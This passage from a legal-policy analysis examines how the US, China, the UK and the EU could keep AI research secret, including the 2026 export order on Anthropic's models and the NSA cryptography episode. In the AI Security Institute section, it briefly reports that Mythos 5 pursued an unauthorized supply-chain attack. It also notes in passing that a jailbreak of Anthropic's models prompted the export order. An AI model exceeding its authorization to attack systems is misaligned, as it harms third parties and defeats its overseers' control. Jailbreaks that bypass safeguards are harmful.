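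Code and weights are less clearly protected speech than an academic paper is, because they do things as well as express ideas. The leading example is *Bernstein v. United States*, which began in the 1990s when Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and the government told him he needed an arms export license. A federal court ruled in 1996 that source code, the human-readable form of a program, is speech. An appeals court agreed in 1999 and struck down the licensing rules as a prior restraint. It then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before a new ruling, so *Bernstein* is an influential argument but not a binding precedent.

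Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss, but not weights. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and claim that the appeals court in *Bernstein* refused to protect object code, but the 1999 opinion left that question open. In a 2001 case about software that unlocks DVDs, another appeals court held that a program can count as speech even though it needs a computer to carry out its instructions. It still upheld a ban on posting the software, because the ban targeted what the software did.

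The outcome of that case is probably the best guide to how courts would treat weights. Researchers publish weights so that others can study them, which gives the publication some claim to protection, but people don't read the numbers themselves to follow an argument. A judge could accept that weights have some expressive value and still allow a narrow restriction on releasing them because of what the model can do. The same judge might not let the government suppress a paper explaining how the developer trained the model. An AI secrecy law would then be more effective at restricting weights, which companies already guard, than ideas, which spread more easily.

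A treaty would not remove these limits. The Supreme Court held in 1957 that an international agreement cannot override the Bill of Rights, so an American researcher could challenge a treaty's ban on publication much as she could challenge an ordinary law.

### Property and compensation

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take private property for public use without just compensation. The Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that trade secrets can be property for this purpose. To decide whether a secrecy order is a taking, courts look mainly at how much it costs the owner, whether it upsets reasonable expectations the owner relied on when investing, and the nature of the government's action.

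A developer that spent billions of dollars on a model and was then ordered to stop selling it would have a serious claim. If the order instead forbade the company to publish the model's weights but let its chatbot stay online, the company would lose very little, because it probably never planned to publish them. Companies that give their weights away to attract customers for other services would lose more. So would university researchers, whose careers depend on publishing and who would find it hardest to put a dollar value on their losses.

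Even a large loss may not count as a taking. In the 1970s a company built a plant in South Carolina to reprocess nuclear fuel, and the government then barred such plants from operating for security reasons. A federal appeals court ruled in 1988 that this was not a taking, in part because owners have no right to use property in a way that endangers the public. The government would surely make the same argument about a dangerous AI model. The argument is weaker if the government keeps using the model, because it then looks more like the government is acquiring an asset than preventing harm. Congress could avoid much of this litigation by writing compensation into the law, as it did for inventors.

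The Fifth Amendment also requires the federal government to follow fair procedures. Mark and Scher discuss the similar duty that the Fourteenth Amendment places on the states. They recommend that a licensing law specify when a developer acquires a legal interest in finishing and releasing a model. A secrecy law would need a similar safeguard, such as a hearing before a judge with a security clearance. Without one, a company might lose its main product because of evidence its own lawyers could not read.

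### What a president could do without Congress

A president could rewrite the 2009 order to remove the ownership condition, but this would not by itself give officials power over private citizens. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. Congress has passed laws that allow secrecy over private knowledge in nuclear matters and patents. A president who claimed the same power over all AI research without a similar law would have to explain why Congress had needed to pass those laws.

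Mark and Scher think the other statutes a president might cite would help little. The Defense Production Act lets the government require companies to fill its orders first and secure supplies for national defense. It is poorly suited to banning a release, and easily copied model weights are hardly scarce. The Supreme Court also now expects clear authorization from Congress when an agency claims power over a question of great economic or political importance, and a rule that made much of AI research secret would raise such a question. Mark and Scher allow that emergency powers might support restrictions in a real emergency, but those powers would be a weak basis for a permanent system.

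Speed would remain a problem even with a new law. Under ordinary procedures, a major regulation can spend 90 days in White House review, up to 60 days open to public comment and another 90 days in final review, for a total of about eight months, not counting drafting. Congress can waive these steps, and rules on military or foreign affairs are exempt from public comment. But a faster process would give researchers less chance to point out that a proposed definition covered too much of computer science.

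### What an AI law would have to define

The Atomic Energy Act could rely on physical things, since a bomb either sustains a nuclear explosion or does not, and only a few materials can be used to make one. An AI law has no comparable object to start from. The draft treaty restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence), but nobody knows which advances those are. A method that lets a hospital train a diagnostic model with less data might also make a general model much more capable. The treaty would let an official body decide such questions and change the categories over time. This would make the law more adaptable, but researchers could not know beforehand whether their next result would be legal to share.

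Numerical limits are clearer but go out of date. A 1971 list that helped military agencies screen patent applications flagged solar cells with more than 20 percent efficiency, a level that household panels now exceed. Limits on AI training would go out of date faster, so a law would need to make each one expire on a set date unless officials gave reasons for renewing it. The law would also have to define what was already public. Congress wrote the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 just after a secret wartime project, whereas companies and universities have published many of the basic methods behind modern AI and taught them to students around the world.

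The law would have to treat an idea, a program, a set of weights and a model's answers separately, because courts may protect them to different degrees and they spread in different ways. It would also have to cover what people remember, since an engineer who changes jobs keeps her sense of which experiments are likely to fail. Banning her from using that knowledge might keep her out of her profession, and the law would have to settle whether she deserved compensation.

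Finally, the law would need a rule for discoveries that no person has made. If a company's AI agent finds a restricted training method and records it in a log, the method might be secret before anyone at the company has read it. Under a strict born-secret rule, an employee who opened the log and emailed it to a colleague abroad could have disclosed the method illegally without understanding what it was. A sensible law would punish only people who knew, or had good reason to know, what they had, and would give them a safe way to report it. The draft treaty includes a reporting system for accidental discoveries. Mark and Scher doubt that a model has speech rights, so restrictions on what it may investigate could be easier to defend than restrictions on a human researcher, though the person who asked the model a question may still have a right to hear the answer.

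## Restricting AI models without classifying them: the American measures of 2026

Most commercial models do not meet the ownership condition for classification, and Congress has passed no secrecy law for AI. In June 2026 the American government still got one leading developer to limit a release and caused another to withdraw its newest models for nearly three weeks. The models stayed unclassified because officials relied on export law and on requests that companies accepted.

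Anyone with access to classified information, whatever their nationality, must protect it until the government releases it. An export control restricts only what goes abroad or reaches a foreigner, so Americans can still use and discuss a model. A request has no legal force, although a company may have good reasons to accept it.

| Measure | Legal basis | Whom it binds | Published reasons | How it ends |
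|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, for comparison | Executive Order 13526 | People and companies with authorized access | Rarely any, though the official must record them | On a set date or event, or when an official declassifies the information |
| Export-control order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, 12 June | Export Control Reform Act and its regulations | Anthropic | No details at the time | The Commerce Department lifted it on 30 June |
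| Limited release of GPT-5.6, 26 June | None named | Nobody by law | A brief explanation from the developer | The developer widens the release |
| Review of new models before release | Executive Order 14409 | Developers that choose to take part | None required | After up to 30 days |
| Reported request to pause cryptography research, late 2026 | None named | Nobody by law, as far as is known | None | No known end date |

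### The export-control order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter that required Anthropic to obtain a license before exporting its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models or transferring them to any foreign person. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, which lets the department tell a particular company that it needs a license without first writing a general rule. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

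Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The order therefore had a much wider effect than its terms required. For example, an American hospital was still entitled to use Fable 5 but lost access along with customers abroad.

The letter cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A department regulation also allows it to require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia.

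Applying these powers to Anthropic's models was new in two respects, according to Mondaq. First, if the model itself was the controlled item, the department had never before controlled a model rather than its weights or source code. Second, the department treated giving someone access to a model as an export. Emailing a file to Paris is plainly an export, but when a customer in Paris queries a model running in Virginia, the customer receives an answer and no part of the model leaves the country. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, asks whether the export is then the weights, the computation or the capability. Because Anthropic complied and the department lifted the order 18 days later, the government did not have to defend its interpretation in court.

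Officials did not publish the letter when they sent it, and Anthropic said they had given it no specific details of the security concern, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, traces the order to an Amazon researcher who had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to officials, who feared it could enable cyberattacks.

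Most of this story is disputed. Reddie says the jailbreak was in Fable 5, while Hoefer refers to Mythos. Anthropic said that models already on the market behaved the same way, and at least one security researcher who saw the work called it defensive research. Another report, from a single source, suggested that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the government had never raised this concern. A jailbreak and foreign access would call for different remedies, since a company can repair a weak safeguard but cannot recover what a foreign group has already copied.

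The department lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Mondaq notes that the letter made no exemption for Fable 5. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported that the department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic began to restore access on 1 July.

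Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. His post did not explain what the analysis had found or what Anthropic had changed. Other developers therefore learned that the government might block a model, but not how to avoid that. Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe models under a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

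### Executive Order 14409 and the voluntary review

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to cooperate. Under the order's plan, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides after consulting other officials, based on a classified benchmark of the model's ability to carry out cyber operations. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

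The 30 days run until the release to partners, so a developer that followed every step could wait longer than 30 days before selling the model to ordinary customers. According to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, an earlier draft proposed up to 90 days, but industry representatives objected that this would slow their releases.

Because the benchmark is classified, a developer cannot work out for itself whether a new model will be covered. It has to ask officials or rely on any results they choose to share. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted in July that the order did not define a covered frontier model and left agencies to settle the details by 1 August.

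The research service also identified risks in the voluntary design. The review will miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the problem. Developers that do take part may face probing questions about how they built and tested their models. Government computers would then hold the answers of competing developers, which would make those computers an attractive target for spies. To reduce this risk, the order requires appropriate protection for the models and the companies' intellectual property, but it leaves the details to the agencies.

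### The framework that officials did not publish

The administration finished the framework for these reviews by the beginning of August but did not make it public. Accounts describe the framework as unclassified. If so, an agency that denies a Freedom of Information Act request for it needs a legal ground other than classification, such as the protection of companies' confidential business information.

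In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that there was no indication of when the White House might release the framework. Neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results of a review, or even disclose that one had taken place. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. The center's Tim Harper argued that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law.

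The group's request seems reasonable. A developer's customers would benefit from knowing how long a review can take, who can extend it, and what happens if a company disagrees with the result. None of this would help an attacker or reveal the questions in the classified benchmark.

The public lost another source of information while officials were writing the framework. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story from June, reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told the Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. The story's sources, unnamed people familiar with the matter, also said that CAISI was still evaluating models internally and that the White House had told it to remove its May announcement of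 testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

Access also became more restricted for an allied government. In September, Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) relayed a report that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared their models with partners. This is a sensible reason for a short delay if a model can break into those systems, but the delay also means that British testers, who might find a flaw the Americans had missed, start later.

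The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered, who could read it, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The Daily Signal has since reported that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models. A review before release would matter more for those models, because nobody can withdraw weights that people have downloaded.

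### The lists of trusted partners

Developers limited access to their strongest models before the government asked them to. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* dates the practice to April 2026, when Anthropic restricted Mythos to approved partners and OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI also restricted a life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, because of concerns about biological weapons.

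Whoever writes such a list decides which companies and public services can protect themselves first. Mozilla used Mythos to fix 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found. Cloudflare found about 2,000 bugs with it, 400 of them serious. A competitor without access would have to find its own flaws more slowly, perhaps after attackers had found them.

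The government became involved in writing these lists in June. The second letter to Anthropic had the clearest legal effect, because it exempted only named organizations from the license requirement. Anthropic described the organizations it could serve as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

On the same day, another developer announced that it had shown its next models to the government and, at the government's request, would release them first to a small group of trusted partners. It had told the government who they were. Mondaq does not name the developer, but the account matches OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6. The developer called the arrangement a "short-term step" and expected to release the models more widely within weeks.

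The company's explanation gives no sign of a legal order. It also does not make clear whether officials could reject a partner or only wanted to know who the partners were. The difference would matter a great deal to a small security company that was left out. Executive Order 14409 goes beyond notification by providing for developers and the government to choose partners together, but it gives no criteria for the choice. It also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a rejected company could not use it to appeal.

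### Voluntary review or licensing in practice

The administration says participation is voluntary, and the text of Executive Order 14409 supports this. The White House included a clause stating that the relevant section does not authorize any mandatory license or permit for developing or releasing AI models, and the order has no penalty for a developer that declines a review. Trump also canceled an earlier signing, saying he didn't want the government to slow innovation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the review of his company's Astra model "productive", which suggests the company did not resent it.

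Critics look instead at what could happen to a developer that refuses. Conner's full title calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Hoefer, writing three days after the order on Anthropic, warned more generally that individual enforcement decisions can together function like a rule before anyone has written one. The Commerce Department had just shown that it could restrict a model by letter, without public comment, and a developer deciding whether to accept a voluntary review would have to take that into account.

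Lutnick's use of "approve" supports the critics, since a company does not ordinarily need approval to sell software. But the block on Fable 5 and the limited release of GPT-5.6 took place before the framework was finished, and officials may have been improvising. OpenAI described its limited release as an interim step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. If that process gives developers quick and predictable answers, it could make sudden orders less common.

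The best test would be a developer that declined the review, released a very capable model, and suffered no consequences. No such case is publicly known, but one could have occurred without outsiders noticing, because nobody has to disclose who takes part. The critics have shown that the government can punish a refusal, but not that it has done so. The possibility is still a serious concern for a company with billions of dollars invested in a model. A published assurance that declining a review would not lead to export controls would partly address that concern.

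### The cryptography findings: what is confirmed

The AI discoveries about encryption are harder to restrict than a new model. A company can delay a model's release, but anyone could find the same mathematical weakness independently. Defenders also need to know enough about the weakness to replace the vulnerable systems, and that knowledge may help an attacker.

In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics behind the affected encryption, so they have existed for as long as the encryption has. The newer "post-quantum" standards are not affected because they use different mathematics.

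The companies also said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on common encryption. They did not attribute any of these measures to a government order.

These findings are separate from four papers that Anthropic published on 30 November. One paper describes an attack on some of the mathematical problems behind two of the post-quantum standards. The attack requires a quantum computer and beats existing methods only at key sizes far larger than anyone uses. A group of more than 20 outside cryptographers judged that it falls far short of breaking the standards. A U.S. official told the Wall Street Journal that the government's later warning concerned a different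 discovery.

The papers show how easily a voluntary secret can leak. Anthropic had shared drafts with outside experts and the government before publication. According to the timeline in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson said that he had been briefed. On 29 November he posted a hash of one paper's title, a string of characters computed from the title that would let him prove later that he had known it. By the next morning, somebody had worked out the title.

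The government issued two statements on 2 December, and many readers thought they conflicted. In one, the NSA described the new discoveries, together with quantum computing, as a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information. In the other, the NSA, the White House's cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to current cryptography.

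Both statements can be true because they address different risks. The NSA's advice was for people who run classified and military networks, where a message may need to stay secret for decades. A weakness that nobody can easily exploit today already matters to them, because an adversary can record the message now and decrypt it later. It matters much less for everyday bank card payments.

The NSA also told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that websites and cryptocurrencies use widely. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the guidance does not describe these methods as broken, and none had government approval for national security systems in the first place. The guidance allows larger versions of older methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a temporary substitute where an operator cannot yet upgrade. Outsiders will read such a list for clues to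 the secret, even if the NSA intended none.

### The reported request to pause research

Much less is certain about what the NSA asked the companies to do. The New York Times and the Financial Times reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and to confine any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. Cornelißen (2026) summarizes both reports in *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* and notes that neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied the request. The New York Times relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. It reported that the NSA made the request before the public warning.

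The request apparently allowed a small team to keep working, so it was narrower than the word "pause" suggests. It might have stopped a company from having dozens of researchers search for more weaknesses, while letting a few of them measure how serious the known ones were. Cornelißen also relays a claim that OpenAI had isolated its cryptography research before the request.

Some evidence supports the reports. Two newspapers published them, although they may have shared sources. The Financial Times had also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic found the flaws, and the companies confirmed this soon afterwards. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said publicly that the discovery was new and valid, according to Head Topics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. His remarks are evidence that the discovery happened, but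 they don't establish what the NSA requested.

The joint statement of 5 December defends the companies' research and does not mention a pause. It cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies may have been replying to the NSA, or only to public critics who blamed them for doing the research at all. The statement describes their testing of models' cryptographic abilities in the present tense, which suggests that they have not abandoned it. Whether they reduced it at the NSA's request is unknown.

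### Which legal power could support such a request

No public account identifies the legal authority for the reported request, and none of the obvious candidates fits well. The companies found the weaknesses with their own models, and nothing public suggests that the government commissioned the work. On those facts, the findings don't meet the ownership condition for classification, just as a privately built model doesn't.

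Classification could still cover some of what the companies learned afterwards. According to Cornelißen's summary of the Times report, the NSA had itself been using AI for months to test encryption standards and was keeping the results secret. If the agency shared any of those results with cleared employees, the employees would have to protect them. A small team would help, because fewer people would need clearances and it would be easier to track which facts came from the government. But the companies' own discoveries would not become classified just because the NSA had made similar ones.

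The Invention Secrecy Act would hardly apply, because a mathematical attack is hard to patent. The Atomic Energy Act covers only nuclear information. Developers' agreements to allow classified tests give officials early access to models but no publicly known power to stop a line of research. Executive Order 14409 does not give them that power either, because its review is voluntary and concerns access to finished or nearly finished models.

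An export-control letter like the one Anthropic received in June would be the most plausible way to compel the companies. The Commerce Department could try to require a license before foreign employees saw the findings. At a company with many foreign researchers, this might shrink the research team considerably. But American employees could continue the work, and the department would have to defend its authority if the company went to court. Export rules also generally exempt published information, and trying to prevent publication would raise the same free speech objections as other prior restraints.

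The NSA therefore most likely asked the companies and relied on them to agree, as it did with academic cryptographers after their dispute of 1977 to 1981. This request reportedly concerned the research itself, whereas the academic arrangement mainly concerned finished papers. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton also appealed to cooperation. Caputo and colleagues quote his statement that developers must act responsibly, as they had promised in the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September.

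The companies would have had reasons to agree even without a threat. A criminal who learned of the weaknesses could use them against the companies' own systems and customers. The companies also depend on the NSA's goodwill, because its director decides which of their future models count as covered frontier models. Anthropic had lost nearly three weeks of sales to an export order in June. A company's lawyers can weigh all this without an official mentioning it, so it is hard to judge from outside how freely a company has agreed.

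An informal request also has no built-in end date. An official who classifies information must set a date or event for its release, but nobody has announced one for these findings or for the reported limits on research. The obvious time to publish would be after the vulnerable encryption is no longer in use. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish replacing it in their systems in the first half of 2027. According to Matishak and Martin, another order that Trump signed in June gives federal agencies until 2030 and 2031 to make the main changes to their most important systems, and until 2035 to finish. Messages that adversaries have already recorded will remain at risk even then, because nobody can re-encrypt a copy that someone else holds.

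## How China, the United Kingdom and the European Union keep AI work secret

China, the United Kingdom and the European Union have different secrecy rules from the United States. The table compares what each may make secret, whether the secrecy can apply to private work, what a company must do to hold secrets, and when the secrecy ends.

| | China | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
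| What may be secret | Matters in six broad fields, plus others the secrecy administration adds | Government information at two levels, Secret and Top Secret | EU institutions' own information, at four levels; member states classify the rest |
| Reach into private work | Unclear, because trade secrets are exempt on paper | Mainly through contracts and patent applications | Only through member states' laws |
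| What a company must do | Obtain a security qualification and control its staff's travel | Obtain a clearance for each site | Obtain a clearance from its own government |
| When secrecy ends | Usually within 10, 20 or 30 years, unless extended | No fixed date | When the body that created the information agrees |

### China's State Secrets Law

China revised its State Secrets Law in February 2024, and the revision took effect that May. The *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (National People's Congress, 2024) lists six fields of state secrets, including defense, diplomacy, economic and social development, and science and technology. A matter qualifies if a leak could harm the country's security or its interests in politics, the economy, defense or foreign affairs. The American order counts only harm to national defense or foreign relations, so a Chinese official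 could more easily justify secrecy to protect an industry. Ross (2024) points out in *China Revised the State Secrets Law* that the law's ambiguity gives the government a lot of discretion.

The three levels (top secret, secret and confidential in the usual translation) depend on how much harm disclosure would cause, much as in the United States. But Chinese officials have less freedom in choosing a level. Central bodies write catalogues that set the level and maximum duration for each kind of secret, and detailed rules from the secrecy administration (国家保密局), *国家秘密定密管理规定* (2025), bar officials from going above or below the listed level. A catalogue can itself be a state secret, so an AI developer might be unable to check whether its kind of work is listed.

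The same rules forbid officials from classifying trade secrets, information that is already lawfully public, or information that has spread beyond control. An open-weight model therefore cannot become a state secret once people have downloaded it. The exemption for trade secrets could matter even more, because new regulations explicitly extended trade secret protection to data and algorithms in June 2026, according to *Data, algorithms added to trade secret regulations* (Cheng, 2026). Read literally, the two sets of rules would keep a private developer's unpublished training methods out of the state secrets system.

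Relying on that reading would be risky for a developer. Under the 2024 text in NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets*, the national and provincial secrecy administrations settle disputes over whether something is a state secret, and they decide the same question for investigators in leak cases. The national administration also helps write the catalogues, so a company claiming the exemption would be arguing with a body that helped define the secret.

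The state has a stronger claim to secrecy over work it pays for. Older rules on scientific secrecy, 科学技术部、国家保密局's *科学技术保密规定* (2015), cover research plans, programs, projects and results, and bind individuals as well as institutions. If a university team builds a model for a state program, the whole project could be secret, including any failure.

Large collections of data can also become secret. If combined data reach a certain precision or scale and meet the law's general tests, whoever holds them for the state must protect them and ask the responsible central department for a decision, even if no catalogue mentions them. Street images for training self-driving cars might be harmless if they cover one district but secret if they cover every road around the country's military bases. The American rule on compilations is narrower because the combination must reveal a relationship that the separate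 items do not.

Companies need a security qualification for some kinds of secret work, including weapons research and building classified computer systems. They must also sign a confidentiality agreement with the agency that hires them, and the authorities can suspend or revoke a company's qualification if it breaks the rules. Staff in posts involving secrets need official approval to go abroad. For a period after they leave those posts, the rules limit their travel and the jobs they may take, so an AI engineer could be unable to join a competitor for some time. The law provides for compensation when secrecy restricts an employee's legitimate interests.

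Some duties apply even to companies that have never sought secret work. A network operator that finds a leaked state secret among its users' posts must stop transmitting it, keep records, report the leak, and delete the material when the authorities ask. These duties would presumably cover a website where developers share models and training data.

China normally keeps top-level secrets for at most 30 years, middle-level secrets for 20 and lowest-level secrets for 10. Agencies must review their secrets every year, and a secret lapses when its period ends unless the agency has extended it. The main exception is a secret that a catalogue lists as "long-term", which an agency cannot release without approval from the central body that wrote the catalogue. Even after a secret lapses, the agency must carry out a separate review before publishing it, so a researcher may still have to wait for permission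 to describe a method that is no longer secret.

### Travel limits on Chinese AI researchers

In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that Chinese agencies had begun requiring some leading AI professionals at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before traveling abroad. The Straits Times' version, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, said officials chose people for their importance to the country and not just their rank or employer. A second Bloomberg story, published in The Business Times in September 2026 as *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, said the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now also needed approval, even for short trips.

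Both stories rely on unnamed sources, and neither establishes how many people the limits cover. They are plausible because China has long restricted the travel of nuclear scientists and executives of state companies, and because the government has since published related rules. Since 15 September 2026, officials have been able to stop citizens who endanger the country's "industrial or technological security" from leaving, AFP reported in *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (The New Indian Express, 2026). People who break technology export rules can also face exit bans. Chong Ja Ian, of the National University of Singapore, told AFP that only actual cases would show outsiders how widely officials interpret these powers.

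Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, may be one such case. Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion, and Beijing later ordered Meta to undo the purchase. The Straits Times cites a Financial Times report that the authorities barred two of Manus' founders from leaving China during the investigation.

It is unclear whether the people who need approval hold any state secrets. If officials have placed them in posts involving secrets, the State Secrets Law requires the approval. If not, China is restricting AI know-how without classifying it. The United States did the same with export controls in June 2026, though its order restricted access to two models, while China is restricting people.

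There is much less evidence of limits on what these researchers may publish. DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025 with a paper on how it had trained the model, and the reports of travel restrictions mention no ban on similar publications. A government could reasonably allow publication and still restrict travel, because a researcher abroad could be recruited, or questioned about work the company chose not to reveal. The travel restrictions also carry a risk for China, because ambitious engineers may decide to leave before they become important enough to need permission.

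### British clearances, official secrets and patents

British classification rests mainly on government policy rather than statute. Most government information is Official, the ordinary tier, and the stricter industrial security rules apply only to Secret and Top Secret. These levels cover the government's information, so a developer's own model would normally stay outside them until the company took on government work.

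In the United Kingdom, a company needs a facility security clearance to hold Secret material on its premises. Under the Ministry of Defence's *MOD Facility Security Clearance Policy and Guidance* (2024), each clearance covers one site, so a developer training a secret model in London and testing it in Cambridge might need two. As in the United States, a government customer or a main contractor must sponsor the company, usually after it has won the work, according to Wired-Gov's *List X Facility Security Clearance Guidance*.

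A developer might instead send its engineers to work inside government buildings. The UK government's *IPSA Policy* (2021) sets out a separate scheme for contractors that supply security-vetted staff but need not hold secrets themselves. This would suit a company that wanted to help an intelligence agency adapt a model without building its own secure rooms. Security Cleared Jobs' *What does Facility Security Clearance mean for contractors?* reports that suppliers may reveal their clearance status only to government staff and other cleared suppliers, so outsiders would struggle to find out which developers hold facility clearances.

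Criminal law backs up these arrangements. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, a civil servant or government contractor commits an offense by making an unauthorized and damaging disclosure about subjects such as defense or international relations. Prosecutors do not have to prove damage if the defendant is a member of the intelligence services. The act can also apply to a journalist who knowingly publishes damaging information from a leak. The House of Lords ruled in 2002 that defendants cannot argue that disclosure was in the public interest, so an engineer who leaked evidence that a secret military model was unsafe could not use that defense.

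The UK's National Security Act 2023 replaced the older Official Secrets Acts, which dealt mainly with spying. It also made it a crime to obtain or disclose a trade secret for a foreign power without authority, punishable by up to 14 years in prison. This protects a private developer's model weights without making them a state secret.

The Patents Act 1977 applies more directly to private inventions. The patent office can forbid an applicant to publish or share an invention if disclosure might harm national security or public safety. The public safety ground could cover an AI method for designing dangerous viruses even if it had no military use. The government must reconsider each ban at least once a year, and it may pay compensation for hardship. As with the American act, a developer can avoid the procedure by not seeking a patent.

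British secrecy has no general expiry date like those in the Chinese law. Departments normally transfer records of historical value to the National Archives after 20 years, but they can keep sensitive ones longer.

### What the AI Security Institute publishes

The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body for advanced models, set out its publication policy when it was called the AI Safety Institute. It publishes a selection of its results, keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the tests, and restricts proprietary, sensitive and national security information. It can therefore withhold a result on several grounds even if nobody has classified it. If a model gave useful advice on making a nerve agent, for example, the institute could report that the safeguards had failed without publishing the questions and answers.

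Companies also influence what the institute publishes, because it depends on them for early access to models. A developer might let testers see an unreleased model only if they agreed to keep its design private. This makes it hard to tell how representative the published results are. A favorable report might mean that a model is safe, or that the worrying findings fell into a restricted category.

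Still, the AI Security Institute has published work that was awkward for itself or its partners. In October 2026 it released an inquiry into an incident of its own, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorized supply-chain attack, one that reaches its target through software the target relies on. Three days later the institute published a study of whether AI coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from limited published information. If they can, withholding the tools achieves little. The American testing center had stopped publishing its assessments months earlier.

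The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes the institute sharing its findings with AI companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts, as well as publishing them. The institute can therefore warn a developer about a flaw without telling the public, which is sensible while the developer is fixing it. The published policy gives less guidance on what should happen if the developer does nothing.

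### The European Union's AI Act and national secrets

The EU's AI Act mostly requires openness toward regulators, but it does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The exclusion applies regardless of who built the system, so it covers a targeting system that a private company makes for an army. A developer that sold one model to both hospitals and the army would still have to meet the act's requirements for the civilian product.

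For example, the act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. If a government commissioned a version trained on secret reports and used it only for defense, the summary could reveal what the reports covered. The exclusion avoids this conflict, but it also removes the act's safeguards from some of the most dangerous uses and leaves national governments to decide what should replace them.

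Regulators who obtain information under the EU's AI Act must protect trade secrets, source code and national security interests. They may request only the data they strictly need and must delete it when they no longer need it. These duties bind only the regulators and do not make the information classified. For some police and immigration systems, if the authority that uses the system also developed it, the technical documents must stay on the authority's premises, and only inspectors with a suitable security clearance may read them.

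The EU classifies information at four levels, from Restricted to Top Secret, but this system mainly covers what its institutions produce or receive. Under the EU treaties, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. A developer in Paris doing secret work for the French army would follow French law, which has two levels, while one in Berlin would follow German law, which has four. No EU office could classify either company's private model. Secrecy also has no single end date across the EU, because each government sets its own rules and EU institutions need the originator's consent to declassify information it gave them.

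### How secrets pass between allies

Governments usually share classified information under a security agreement. The agreement sets out how the two countries' classification levels correspond, and it requires the receiving government to protect the information and to get the supplying government's consent before passing it to anyone else. Officials call this consent rule originator control. It makes governments more willing to share, because they keep a veto over who else receives their secrets.

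Countries' classification levels do not always match. Britain no longer uses Confidential for its own information, but its Ministry of Defence requires a facility clearance for a foreign partner's Confidential material. A British developer might therefore need a secure site to read an allied report on its own model. Engineers may also need clearance to visit each other's secure sites, which the ministry's Industry Security Assurance Centre provides through its International Visits Control Office.

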